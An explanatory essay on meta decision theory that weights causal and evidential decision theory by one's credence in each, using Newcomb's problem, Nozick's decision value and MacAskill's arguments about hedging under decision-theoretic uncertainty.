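# Meta decision theory: weighting rival decision theories by credence in their correctness

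## What do causal and evidential decision theory disagree about?

Decision theory is the study of how people should choose when they are unsure what their options will lead to. Its two best-known theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), often recommend the same option, but in some cases they recommend opposite ones. Philosophers have argued about those cases for more than fifty years without agreeing on which theory is right. Meta decision theory is a rule for someone who is unsure between them. She weights the value that each theory assigns to an option by her confidence in that theory, then takes the option with the highest total. CDT and EDT calculate these values differently.

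### Expected value

CDT and EDT use the same basic quantities. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the chooser. The expected value of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If utility is measured in dollars, a ticket that pays $20 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails has an expected value of 0.5 × $20, or $10. On both theories, the right option is the one with the highest expected value.

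A person's choice can change how probable the outcomes are. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she should not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as fixed, when studying makes it more likely. Suppose her credence that she will pass is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't. Passing is worth 1 to her if she has studied and 5 if she has had fun instead; failing is worth −8 and −2 respectively. Studying then has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

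This calculation uses the probability of passing *if* she studies, and that "if" has two readings. EDT uses the evidential reading, which is how likely she is to pass given the information that she studies. CDT uses the causal reading, which is how likely studying is to result in a pass. The two probabilities are about the same for the student, because her studying is evidence that she will pass precisely by helping to cause it. But one event can be evidence of another without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the coin lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, though the first toss has no influence on the second.

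### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which this matters is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb. A person has two boxes in front of her. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice, and it put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. She knows all of this, and that the predictor is very reliable. In the version used in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023), the predictor has been right in 99% of previous cases.

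| | Opaque box full (predictor expected one-boxing) | Opaque box empty (predictor expected two-boxing) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Assume that she cares only about the money, and that her utility is proportional to it.

EDT ranks options by their evidential expected value. Writing A for an option, O for an outcome and V(O) for the value of that outcome, the formula is:

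EEV(A) = the sum, over all outcomes O, of P(O given A) × V(O)

P(O given A) is an ordinary conditional probability: the probability that O and A are both true, divided by the probability that A is. Given that she takes one box, it is 99% likely that the predictor foresaw this and filled the opaque box. Given that she takes two, it is 99% likely that the box is empty. So:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
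- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT therefore recommends one-boxing by a wide margin. With these payoffs, it would do so whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeded 50.05%.

CDT ranks options by their causal expected value:

CEV(A) = the sum, over all outcomes O, of P(if A were done, O would follow) × V(O)

Robert Stalnaker suggested this use of "if it were done" conditionals in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. (Other versions of CDT avoid such conditionals, but they agree about Newcomb's problem.) The prediction is in the past, so nothing the chooser does now can affect what is in the opaque box. Her credence that she would get the million if she took one box is therefore just her credence that the million is already there. Call that credence p. Then:

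- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by $1,000, whatever p is. If she thinks the box is as likely full as empty, the values are $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing. If she is nearly sure that it is empty, both values are much lower, but the gap is the same. So CDT recommends two-boxing, and she can see this without a settled opinion about the contents.

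The two theories also imply very different stakes. Two-boxing is worse by $979,000 under EDT, while one-boxing is worse by $1,000 under CDT.

No such predictor is known to exist, but the same disagreement can arise without one. Suppose the police hold two people in separate cells. If both confess, each gets five years, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets eight years. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and confessing gets a prisoner a shorter sentence whatever the other does. Now suppose the two think alike, so each is 80% confident that the other will make the same choice. Given that a prisoner confesses, the expected sentence is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 years. Given that the prisoner stays silent, it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years. EDT recommends silence, since silence is good evidence that the other prisoner is silent too. CDT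 recommends confessing, because neither prisoner can influence the other's choice, just as choosing between the boxes cannot change what is in the opaque one.

### The case for each answer

The simplest argument for one-boxing is that nearly all one-boxers get a million dollars, while nearly all two-boxers get a thousand. Everyone involved knows this beforehand. If the aim is to get as much money as possible, it seems odd to call two-boxing the rational choice. Philosophers call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, after the taunt "If you're so rational, why ain'cha rich?"

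Causalists agree that one-boxers are richer but deny that this counts in favor of one-boxing. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* compares one-boxers with business-class passengers, who are on average richer than economy passengers, although buying a business-class ticket won't make anyone rich. A one-boxer who gets the million was standing in front of a full box, so she could have taken $1,001,000 but took $1,000,000. A typical two-boxer faces an empty box and takes $1,000, the most anyone could get in that situation. On this view, the predictor rewards people for being disposed to choose irrationally. A causalist can even grant that it would be rational to make oneself a one-boxer before the prediction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and still hold that taking one box is a mistake once the boxes are on the table.

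Two-boxers argue that someone who knew what was in the opaque box would always advise taking both boxes. Suppose the chooser has a friend who saw the predictor prepare the boxes and wants her to get as much money as possible. The friend will tell her to take both whether the opaque box is empty or full, because she gets a thousand more either way. The chooser can work out this advice without hearing it, and it would be strange to act against what she knows a better-informed friend would say.

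EDT has a related odd implication in another variant from the same textbook. The predictor threatens to show the chooser what is in the opaque box unless she pays £100,000, a tenth of the prize. EDT implies that she should pay to avoid this free information. Once she sees the contents, her choice is no longer evidence about them, so under EDT she should take both boxes. If she is going to do that, the predictor has probably foreseen it and left the opaque box empty.

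Evidentialists reply that conditional probability has an exact definition, whereas philosophers still disagree about what causation is, which counts in favor of a theory of rational choice that can do without causation. They also argue that on a standard account of utility, due to Richard Jeffrey, an act's evidential expected value is its desirability, so causalists have to accept that a rational person sometimes picks the less desirable of two acts. Causalists answer that "desirable" here only means that the act would be good news. Learning that she is about to one-box would be excellent news for the chooser, but in their view the point of choosing is to bring good things about, and one-boxing does nothing to put the money in the box.

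Much of this disagreement is about which comparison matters. The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument compares people who one-box with people who two-box, most of whom faced boxes with different contents. The argument from the informed friend holds the contents of the box fixed and compares the two acts. Both comparisons are accurate, but that doesn't show that either is the right test of a rational choice. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) similarly complains that writers often claim one theory outperforms another without defining what it means for a theory to perform well.

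Functional decision theory, another non-causal alternative to CDT, also recommends one-boxing. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) says people should treat their decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best result.

### How philosophers divide

Nozick tried Newcomb's problem on friends and students. Almost all of them found the answer obvious, but they split about evenly over what it was, each half "thinking that the opposing half is just being silly" (quoted in *Newcomb's Problem*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews).

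Professional philosophers are not much closer to agreement. The 2020 PhilPapers survey, which Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, describe, went out to 7,685 philosophers around the world, and 1,785 of them (23%) completed it. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,071 of those gave an answer on Newcomb's problem:

| Answer | Share of those answering |
| --- | --- |
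| Accept or lean towards two boxes | 39.03% |
| Accept or lean towards one box | 31.19% |
| Other | 30.81% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one answer. The remaining 714 skipped the question or said they did not know the issue well enough. In comparable departments, support for one-boxing had fallen by 1.2 percentage points since the previous survey in 2009, and support for two-boxing by 0.2.

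Specialists lean more clearly towards two-boxing. Excluding "other" answers, 22.7% of respondents who work on decision theory chose one box, compared with 46.1% of everyone else. It is hard to say how much weight this deserves. Specialists have thought about the problem for longer, but people who already find causal reasoning natural may be more likely to take up the subject. The survey is also an imperfect guide to support for the theories, because respondents were choosing between boxes rather than theories, and a one-boxer might prefer functional decision theory to EDT.

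Still, more than a fifth of the specialists who picked a side chose one box. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues) concludes from such expert disagreement that nobody should be close to certain that CDT is correct. Someone who accepts this might have a credence of 0.7 in CDT and 0.3 in EDT. The two theories recommend different choices, so whatever she does, she acts against one that she takes seriously. She could follow CDT, which she finds more credible, and take both boxes for the extra $1,000. Or she could take only one box because, if EDT is right, taking both would be a $979,000 mistake. CDT and EDT are first-order decision theories, meaning rules for choosing under uncertainty about the world, such as what is in a box. The question is what she should do when she is also uncertain which of these rules is correct.

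## How is meta expected value calculated, and what do the weights mean?

Someone packing for a trip doesn't settle on the likeliest weather and ignore the rest. She also thinks about how bad a soaking would be, and may pack a coat for a 20% chance of rain. Meta Decision Theory (MDT) treats uncertainty about decision theories in the same way. It is the rule to choose the option with the highest meta expected value (MEV). If Cr(D) is her credence that decision theory D is correct, and V_D(A) is the value of option A according to D, then:

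MEV(A) = the sum, over all decision theories D, of Cr(D) × V_D(A)

For EDT and CDT, these values are the evidential and causal expected values, which already account for her uncertainty about the world, such as whether the opaque box is full. The credences, which add up to 1, represent her uncertainty about the theories.

### Working through Newcomb's problem

Take the version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is 99% reliable, and suppose the chooser has a credence of 0.9 in CDT and 0.1 in EDT. She also thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty. The values already calculated for each theory then give these totals:

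- One-boxing: 0.1 × $990,000 + 0.9 × $500,000 = $549,000
- Two-boxing: 0.1 × $11,000 + 0.9 × $501,000 = $452,000

MDT recommends that she take one box, even though she thinks CDT, which recommends taking both, is nine times as likely to be correct as EDT. Two-boxing brings an extra $1,000 under CDT, which counts for 0.9 × $1,000, or $900. It loses $979,000 under EDT, which counts for 0.1 × $979,000, or $97,900. The total for one-boxing is therefore $97,000 higher.

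Her guess about the opaque box doesn't change this gap. If she were 90% sure that the box was full, the causal value of both options would rise by $400,000, and the totals would be $909,000 and $812,000.

The $549,000 is what she would calculate if she thought one-boxing had a 54.9% chance of yielding the million. That percentage mixes an evidential probability (99%) with a causal one (50%), so the total is not her expected winnings on either theory. It is useful only for comparison with the totals of her other options. Even that comparison is valid only if a dollar counts for as much under EDT as under CDT, which needs a separate argument.

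The formula can include more than two theories. Suppose she moves 0.05 of her credence from CDT to functional decision theory, which assigns the same values as EDT in this case. The meta expected value is then $573,500 for one-boxing and $427,500 for two-boxing. EDT and functional decision theory give different recommendations in some other cases, but both favor one-boxing here, so their credences combine to support it.

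### When does the less credible theory decide?

With two theories and two options, only the credences and the stakes matter, where the stakes for a theory are the difference in value between the options according to it. EDT's recommendation wins when:

Cr(EDT) × stakes for EDT > Cr(CDT) × stakes for CDT

MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, his Oxford doctoral thesis, divides the stakes for EDT by the stakes for CDT and calls the result the relative stakes ratio. Call it r. Since the two credences add up to 1, Cr(CDT) is 1 − Cr(EDT), and the condition becomes Cr(EDT) × r > 1 − Cr(EDT). Rearranged, it is:

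Cr(EDT) > 1/(1 + r)

In the example, r is $979,000 divided by $1,000, or 979, so the threshold is 1/980, about 0.1%. If MDT is right and value is proportional to money, anyone whose credence in EDT is above that should take one box.

For most people, value isn't proportional to money over such a range. MacAskill reports that he would be roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 1% chance of $1 million, so the million is worth about 100 times as much to him as the thousand. Taking the thousand as 1 unit, and assuming a perfect predictor, the stakes are 100 − 1 = 99 units for EDT and 1 unit for CDT. This 99 to 1 ratio gives him a threshold of 1%. The calculation assumes that the extra thousand is worth the same to him whether or not he also gets the million. If it would be worth less to him once he had the million, the stakes for CDT are smaller and the threshold is lower.

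The threshold credence in EDT, above which meta expected value favors one-boxing, depends heavily on the amounts of money involved. In a 1991 lecture, published in Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024), Robert Nozick varied the money in the transparent box and kept the rest of the problem the same. With a 99% reliable predictor and value proportional to money, EDT recommends one-boxing as long as the transparent box holds less than $980,000, while CDT recommends two-boxing if it holds anything at all. If the box holds X, the stakes are $980,000 − X for EDT and X for CDT, so the threshold is X divided by $980,000.

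| Money in the transparent box | Relative stakes ratio | Take one box if credence in EDT is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | 979,999 | 0.0001% |
| $1,000 | 979 | 0.1% |
| $98,000 | 9 | 10% |
| $490,000 | 1 | 50% |
| $900,000 | 0.09 | 92% |

Someone with a credence of 0.1 in EDT should therefore take one box if the transparent box holds less than $98,000, and both boxes if it holds more.

The stakes aren't always higher under EDT. For two prisoners who each think it 80% likely that the other will make the same choice, silence is better by 1.6 years under EDT. Confessing is better under CDT, by one year if the other prisoner stays silent and by three if the other confesses. If a prisoner thinks those equally likely, the causal stakes are two years, r is 0.8 and the threshold is 56%. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, her guess about the other prisoner affects the threshold, because she gains more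 by confessing if the other confesses too. The threshold ranges from about 47% to 62% across the guesses consistent with her 80% figure.

Changing the payoffs can greatly change the credence in EDT needed to favor cooperation. In one example from Nozick's Tanner Lectures on Human Values, each player gets 1,000 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1,001 and the other player gets nothing. For someone certain that the other player will choose as she does, cooperating is better by 999 according to EDT, and defecting is better by 1 according to CDT. Meta expected value therefore favors cooperation if her credence in EDT is above 0.1%.

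The simplest rival to MDT is My Favourite Theory, the rule of following whichever theory one finds most credible, whatever the stakes. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in CDT would take both boxes, even if the transparent box held only one cent. With two theories, this rule sets the threshold at 50%, so it agrees with MDT whenever the stakes are equal or the more credible theory also has the higher stakes. It is attractive because it doesn't require comparing the sizes of losses under EDT and CDT. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, argue against it as a response to uncertainty about what one ought to do, including moral uncertainty.

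Hedging means letting a less credible theory decide when much more is at stake according to it. MacAskill and colleagues point out that MDT implies hedging, but that someone can hedge without accepting MDT. For instance, a more cautious person might follow the less credible theory only when its stakes were at least a thousand times higher. She would be hedging, but she would still take both boxes in the standard case, where the stakes are 979 times higher.

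### Where the rule came from

Nozick credits the idea to a graduate seminar where several students, David Cope in particular, asked how anyone could be certain of either theory when both had such strong arguments. He also noticed that people's choices in Newcomb's problem seem to change with the amount in the transparent box, which suggested to him that nobody fully trusts the argument they follow. A lecture he gave became *Decision-Value*, the second chapter of his book *The Nature of Rationality* (1993).

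According to MacAskill, he and the philosopher Toby Ord came up with the idea in conversation and only later discovered that Nozick had written about it. In 2013, as wdmacaskill on the discussion site LessWrong, he posted the abstract of a paper on what he called Meta Decision Theory (MDT). The paper became a chapter of his 2014 thesis. The first half of the thesis defends a general rule for people who are uncertain what they ought to do: they should weight the value each theory gives an option by their credence in that theory. MDT applies this rule to decision theories.

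MacAskill (2016), in the *Journal of Philosophy* article *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, motivates the approach only briefly and concentrates on what it would imply for the dispute between CDT and EDT. He uses uncertainty between the two theories to argue that CDT is more defensible than it looks, whereas Nozick wanted to replace both.

The 2013 abstract by wdmacaskill promised an appendix with an axiomatisation of the causal version of MDT, which would list conditions on a person's preferences and prove that anyone who meets them chooses as if maximising MEV. The appendix seems to have been dropped. The thesis chapter's only appendix is on a different subject, and the abstract of the 2016 article doesn't mention axioms. It is unclear whether MacAskill ever published them. Without them, the case for adding up weighted values rests largely on an analogy: taking expected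 values is a good way to handle uncertainty about the world, so it should be a good way to handle uncertainty about decision theories too.

### Nozick's decision value

Nozick's formula looks almost the same as MacAskill's. He gives each act a decision value, DV:

DV(A) = Wc × CEV(A) + We × EEV(A)

CEV and EEV are the causal and evidential expected values, which Nozick calls utilities. Wc and We are the weights, and a person should choose an act with the highest decision value. At first Nozick describes the weights as degrees of confidence in the two theories, which might not add up to 1 because the theories could both be wrong. If he had stopped there, he would have stated MDT more than twenty years before MacAskill's thesis.

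In his Tanner Lectures on Human Values, Nozick suggests that both ways of evaluating acts are legitimate, and that the weights are "measures of the legitimate force of each principle" rather than a hedge against having picked the wrong theory. He thinks that neither theory is adequate alone, and that both what an act causes and what it indicates give real reasons for or against it.

If Wc is 0.9 and We is 0.1, this formula recommends exactly what MDT recommends to someone with credences of 0.9 in CDT and 0.1 in EDT. But the 0.1 means different things in the two views. A user of MDT thinks there is a 10% chance that EDT is the correct theory of rational choice and a 90% chance that the evidence her act provides is no reason at all. Nozick thinks that evidence is certainly a reason, but one with modest weight. If someone produced a conclusive argument for CDT, a user of MDT would stop hedging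 and take both boxes. Nozick doesn't expect such an argument, and someone certain of his view would keep giving weight to both considerations.

Nozick knew that this committed him to a view he had once rejected. His 1969 paper on Newcomb's problem describes a case in which the same genes incline people towards a certain career and a terrible disease. Choosing the career is evidence of having the genes but does not cause the disease, and he had thought it absurd to avoid the career because of that evidence. Decision value gives the evidence some weight. In reply, he points to the Calvinists, whose interest in signs of salvation, rather than its causes, had large social effects. This is good evidence that such considerations influence people, but it hardly shows that they should. MDT also counts the evidence against the career for anyone with some credence in EDT, but a causalist may find this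 easier to accept as a precaution than as a genuine reason.

Nozick's formula also has room for further terms, and he adds one for symbolic utility:

DV(A) = Wc × CEV(A) + We × EEV(A) + Ws × SU(A)

SU(A) is the utility an act has because of what it symbolises. For example, people may support spending more on rescuing a trapped miner than on safety measures that would save more lives, partly because of what leaving him there would mean. The miner's survival and living in a society that cares about its members both have ordinary utility. SU(A) adds a new way for the act to be connected to these things, by symbolising them as well as by causing them or being evidence of them.

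Nozick keeps symbolic utility in a separate term because it doesn't behave like an expected value. A one-in-ten chance of achieving a goal need not have a tenth of the symbolic utility of achieving it, and may not symbolise the goal at all. What an act symbolises can also depend on the alternatives. Staying silent in the Prisoner's Dilemma can symbolise being a cooperative person, but only because the prisoner could have confessed and would have done better by confessing, whatever the other did. MDT has no corresponding term, unless someone has credence in a decision theory that counts symbolic utility.

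### Does Nozick's view leave too much unexplained?

MacAskill calls Nozick's view decision-theoretic pluralism and thinks it has gaps that MDT doesn't have. One is that Nozick doesn't explain why evidential considerations should get a weight of 0.1 rather than 0.4, whereas MDT has a principled answer because its weights are the person's credences. Nozick also doesn't settle whether a person should use the same weights in every decision. He admits in the Tanner Lectures on Human Values that he has no theory of the weights and says he would welcome one, just as he would welcome a theory of which prior probabilities to start from when learning from evidence.

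Weights are somewhat easier to set if they are credences. Meta decision theory (MDT) tells people to use their credences but not what those credences should be, so part of the problem remains. But people can work on it in a familiar way, by considering the arguments for and against evidential decision theory (EDT) and the disagreement among experts. It is much less clear what would count as evidence that a legitimate consideration has a force of 0.1.

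There is a further difficulty about the weights, which Nozick raises himself. An act's evidential expected value already reflects what the act causes, because causing an outcome is one way of being evidence for it. Adding CEV and EEV therefore seems to count the causal part twice. He asks whether the evidential term should cover only the part of the probabilities that doesn't come from causal influence. The obvious way to do this is to replace EEV(A) with EEV(A) − CEV(A), and the formula then simplifies to:

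DV(A) = (Wc − We) × CEV(A) + We × EEV(A)

Equal weights would now cancel the causal term and turn the person into a pure evidentialist, which can't be what someone who wants to respect both considerations intends. So the weights have no clear meaning until this question is answered. MDT avoids the problem because EDT and CDT can't both be the whole truth, and the sum weights each theory's value by the probability that the theory is correct.

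MacAskill also asks why the two values should be added rather than combined in some other way. If the weights are credences, the values are added because an expected value is by definition a sum of values weighted by probabilities. Nozick adds them for simplicity. He says that many other structures would give both considerations a role, but that it would be premature to look at anything more complicated, and that a weighted sum may lack some desirable features. MacAskill therefore explains the addition that Nozick adopts as a working assumption, but the explanation is only as strong as the analogy between uncertainty about theories and uncertainty about the world.

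MacAskill's remaining doubt is whether there could be two kinds of decision-theoretic value. Pluralists in ethics say that different things, such as wellbeing and knowledge, are both good. In Newcomb's problem only money is at stake, and the two "values" differ in how they take account of uncertainty about it. Nozick has a better answer, which needs only one kind of utility. What he says about symbolic utility applies to the other terms as well, so acts can be connected to the same utility by causing it, indicating it or symbolising it. A causalist will deny that indicating a good outcome gives anyone a reason to act, but that is the original dispute between CDT and EDT, not a special problem for combining them.

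MacAskill also complains that Nozick gives almost no argument for interpreting the weights as legitimate force rather than uncertainty. People are plainly uncertain about decision theory, and that uncertainty can explain why the stakes matter without any new kind of reason. Nozick does give something close to an argument in the Tanner Lectures on Human Values, where he imagines pills that turn people into consistent followers of one theory. In a world full of Newcomb problems with large prizes, taking the EDT pill would have better consequences, so CDT itself would recommend it. In a world full of cases like the career and the disease, followers of EDT would keep giving up benefits for nothing, so EDT would recommend the CDT pill. He concludes that there may be no single best principle for every world, and that adjustable weights let people fit their principles to the world they live in.

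This is a reason to care about which dispositions pay off, but a weaker reason to think that each theory captures part of what makes an act rational. Causalists already distinguish becoming a one-boxer before the prediction from taking one box afterwards, and they can draw the same distinction for the pills.

### The Four-box Predictor

Another of MacAskill's arguments against Nozick uses a case that Ord suggested. The chooser faces two opaque boxes, A and C, and two transparent boxes, B and D. She will take A and C regardless, and can add B, D, both or neither. B contains a stick of gum, and D contains a wish that will save a million children. The predictor is never wrong. It put an identical wish in A if it predicted that she would leave B, and otherwise left A empty. It put a wish and a stick of gum in C if it predicted that she would leave D, and otherwise left C empty.

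In the table, X is the value she expects from what is already in the opaque boxes. Her choice cannot change the contents, so under CDT X is the same for every option.

| Boxes taken | Value under EDT | Value under CDT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and C | 2 million lives + 1 stick of gum | X |
| A, B and C | 1 million lives + 2 sticks of gum | X + 1 stick of gum |
| A, C and D | 2 million lives | X + 1 million lives |
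| All four | 1 million lives + 1 stick of gum | X + 1 million lives + 1 stick of gum |

EDT recommends taking only A and C, and CDT recommends taking all four. But taking A, C and D is a very close second on both theories and has the highest MEV for almost any credences. With a credence of 0.1 in EDT, its MEV is higher than that of taking all four boxes by 100,000 lives minus one stick of gum, and higher than that of taking only A and C by 900,000 lives minus a tenth of a stick. Even if a stick of gum were worth as much as a life, taking A, C and D would have the highest MEV for any credence in EDT between about one in a million and 999,999 in a million.

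The chooser faces two Newcomb problems at once. With boxes A and B, a million lives are at stake according to EDT but only a stick of gum according to CDT, so MDT recommends leaving B, as EDT does. With C and D the stakes are reversed, so MDT recommends taking D, as CDT does. My Favourite Theory can never recommend this combination because it makes her follow the same theory in both problems, which means risking a million lives for a stick of gum in one of them.

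MacAskill compares this with a medical case of a kind that the philosopher Frank Jackson made well known. A doctor has three drugs. One will cure her patient and one will kill him, but she can't tell which is which. The third is certain to cure him almost completely. She should give him the third drug, although she knows that one of the others would be better. "Should" seems to have two senses here. In one sense she should give the drug that will cure him completely, and in the other she should give the safe one. If EDT and CDT are the only candidates, the chooser with the four boxes is in the same position. It is sensible for her to take boxes A, C and D, although she knows that the correct theory doesn't recommend doing so.

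According to MDT, she ought to take A, C and D in the sense that accounts for her uncertainty, but in the sense that first-order theories address, she ought to take either A and C or all four boxes, depending on which theory is correct. With suitable weights, Nozick's formula also picks A, C and D, so the case doesn't show that he gives bad advice. MacAskill objects that on Nozick's view, decision value is the true theory, so there is no sense in which she ought to do anything other than take A, C and D. MacAskill thinks this misdescribes the situation, because she is making a safe bet without knowing which theory is correct.

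Nozick could reply that it only looks like a bet to someone who already believes just one theory is correct. If causal and evidential considerations both have force, then the evidential reason is far stronger with A and B, the causal reason is with C and D, and she should act on the stronger reason each time. He can also keep something like MacAskill's other "ought". A person who thinks that promises and welfare both matter can say that her promise alone favors going to the party, but that she ought to stay with her sick friend. Similarly, the evidence alone favors taking A and C, and the causal effects alone favor taking everything. The analogy with the doctor doesn't settle the matter, because there is a fact about which drug will cure her patient, and Nozick and MacAskill disagree about whether there is a similar fact about decision theories. The case mainly shows how different the two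 readings of the weights are. The better evidence against Nozick is that he can't say where his weights come from.

Someone undecided between the two readings can treat Nozick's view as another first-order theory and include it in the MEV sum. Suppose she has a credence of 0.6 in CDT, 0.2 in EDT and 0.2 in Nozick's view. If we ignore symbolic utility and give his two principles equal weights of 0.5, her credence in his view is split evenly between CDT and EDT, so she should choose as if she had a credence of 0.7 in CDT and 0.3 in EDT. She has to decide what Nozick's weights are before she can calculate this.

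## Why should uncertainty about decision theory affect what one does?

MDT assumes that a person's credences in decision theories affect what she should do. Someone could object that if CDT is correct, she should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and her doubts about CDT are just a fact about her psychology. MacAskill and colleagues (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2021) answer with cases in which following CDT or EDT alone seems wrong.

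### When one theory is indifferent

Two of their cases keep the 99% reliable predictor from Newcomb's problem and change only the contents of the transparent box. The box holds $980,000 in Almost Equal Amounts and nothing in Empty Box.

In Almost Equal Amounts, one-boxing has an evidential expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Two-boxing has 0.99 × $980,000 + 0.01 × $1,980,000, which is also $990,000, so EDT is indifferent. In Empty Box, CDT is indifferent because also taking the empty box causes neither gain nor loss.

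| | Advantage of two-boxing under EDT | Advantage of two-boxing under CDT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost Equal Amounts | $0 | $980,000 |
| Empty Box | −$980,000 | $0 |

Suppose someone facing Almost Equal Amounts has a credence of 0.9 in EDT and 0.1 in CDT. Taking both boxes costs her nothing if EDT is correct and gains her $980,000 if CDT is. Two-boxing therefore dominates, because it is at least as good according to both theories and better according to CDT. It seems clear that she should take both boxes. In Empty Box, it seems just as clear that someone with a credence of 0.9 in CDT should take only the opaque box.

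Suppose that people should do whatever the correct theory recommends. Then if EDT is correct, nothing favors two-boxing in Almost Equal Amounts, and if CDT is correct, nothing favors one-boxing in Empty Box. Neither theory supports both verdicts, but MDT does for anyone with some credence in each theory.

Two other views also support both verdicts. One is Nozick's decision value, as long as both weights are positive, and on his reading the weights have nothing to do with uncertainty. The other is a rule of following one theory and using the second only to break ties, but this rule looks much worse if the amounts change slightly. Someone who follows EDT and breaks ties with CDT will take both boxes when the transparent box holds $980,000. If it holds $979,999, EDT favors one-boxing by a single dollar, so she will take only the opaque box. It is hard to believe that one dollar should make that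 difference to a person who thinks CDT might be correct. MacAskill and colleagues treat dominance as an extreme case of a wider sensitivity to stakes, which they defend separately with a pair of high-stakes predictor cases.

### Paying to learn the correct theory

Their other argument uses a case they call Moral Newcomb, where the boxes contain doses of a cure for a fatal disease. One box certainly holds one dose. The other holds ten if a highly reliable predictor expected the chooser to take only that box, and none otherwise. Before she decides, a time machine delivers a book from the year 10,000, which she can read for $5. According to its cover, people have by then discovered the correct decision theory, with arguments that convince everyone who reads them. The book is also described there as applying the theory to her exact problem.

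If EDT is correct, one-boxing straight away is better than paying $5 and then one-boxing, and if CDT is correct, the same is true of two-boxing. So if she ought to do whatever the correct theory recommends, she ought not to buy the book, even though refusing to pay seems reckless with lives at stake. She will forget the book's contents as soon as she has chosen, which rules out other reasons for buying it, such as curiosity or the fame of announcing the answer.

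She can use MDT to calculate what the book is worth. Suppose that the predictor is practically infallible and that she has a credence of 0.9 in CDT and 0.1 in EDT. One-boxing saves nine more lives under EDT, and two-boxing saves one more under CDT. Weighted by her credences, each advantage comes to 0.9 of a life, so the two options are tied. Whichever she picks, the chance that she is wrong carries an expected loss of 0.9 of a life, which she could avoid by buying the book for $5.

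### How much do these arguments prove?

MacAskill and colleagues think the dominance and book arguments support only the claim that some sense of "ought" takes uncertainty about decision theories into account. Accepting this claim doesn't commit a person to hedging, since they could use the less credible theory only to break ties. But MacAskill and colleagues think that anyone who accepts such an "ought" should plausibly accept hedging too. In debates about moral uncertainty, most people who accept the "ought" but resist hedging do so because they doubt that stakes can be compared across theories, and MacAskill and colleagues think such comparisons are much easier between EDT and CDT.

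The book example arguably supports a stronger conclusion than they draw from it. Under My Favourite Theory, she shouldn't buy the book, because CDT is the theory she finds most credible, and according to CDT the $5 is wasted. A rule of choosing the option most likely to be right would also exclude buying it, because buying it, like prescribing the safe drug in Jackson's medical case, is certain to be slightly wrong whichever theory is correct. Anyone who thinks she should buy it is weighing a small, certain loss against a large, possible one, and hedging requires the same kind of weighing.

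None of this establishes the MEV formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that a person who maximises expected utility may be averse to risk, because the utility of an outcome need not rise in proportion to how good it is. Someone who applied this risk aversion to decision theories would take both boxes in Almost Equal Amounts, take one in Empty Box and buy the book. But the credence in EDT she needed to justify one-boxing in the standard problem might differ from the credence MDT requires.

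### Does only the correct theory matter?

Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden reject even the weak conclusion for morality. On their view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls externalism, what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on her beliefs or evidence about everything else, but not on her beliefs about those principles. They agree that Jackson's doctor should prescribe the safe drug, because her uncertainty is about the drugs and not about morality.

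An externalist about decision theory would say that if CDT is correct, people ought to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem however much credence they have in EDT. She would call buying the book a mistake, though perhaps an understandable one. The three philosophers give different arguments, which don't all apply equally well to decision theory.

Weatherson objects to the motive behind hedging. A person who adjusts her behavior to her credences in moral theories is trying to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. Weatherson thinks this is a fetish, and that a good person cares directly about things like other people's welfare. The objection seems weaker in Moral Newcomb, where the chooser can care only about saving lives and still not know whether to count the lives her choice would save or the lives it would indicate are saved.

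Harman argues that if people's moral beliefs affected what they ought to do, ignorance of basic moral principles would excuse wrongdoing, which she thinks it doesn't. It is easier to accept that ignorance is no excuse for serious wrongs that the wrongdoer should have recognised than for a mistake about Newcomb's problem, where people have studied the arguments for decades and still disagree.

Hedden argues that any rule for taking moral uncertainty into account would have to compare the sizes of value differences across theories, and that nobody can make such comparisons. How strong this argument is for decision theory depends on whether EDT and CDT can use the same values for outcomes.

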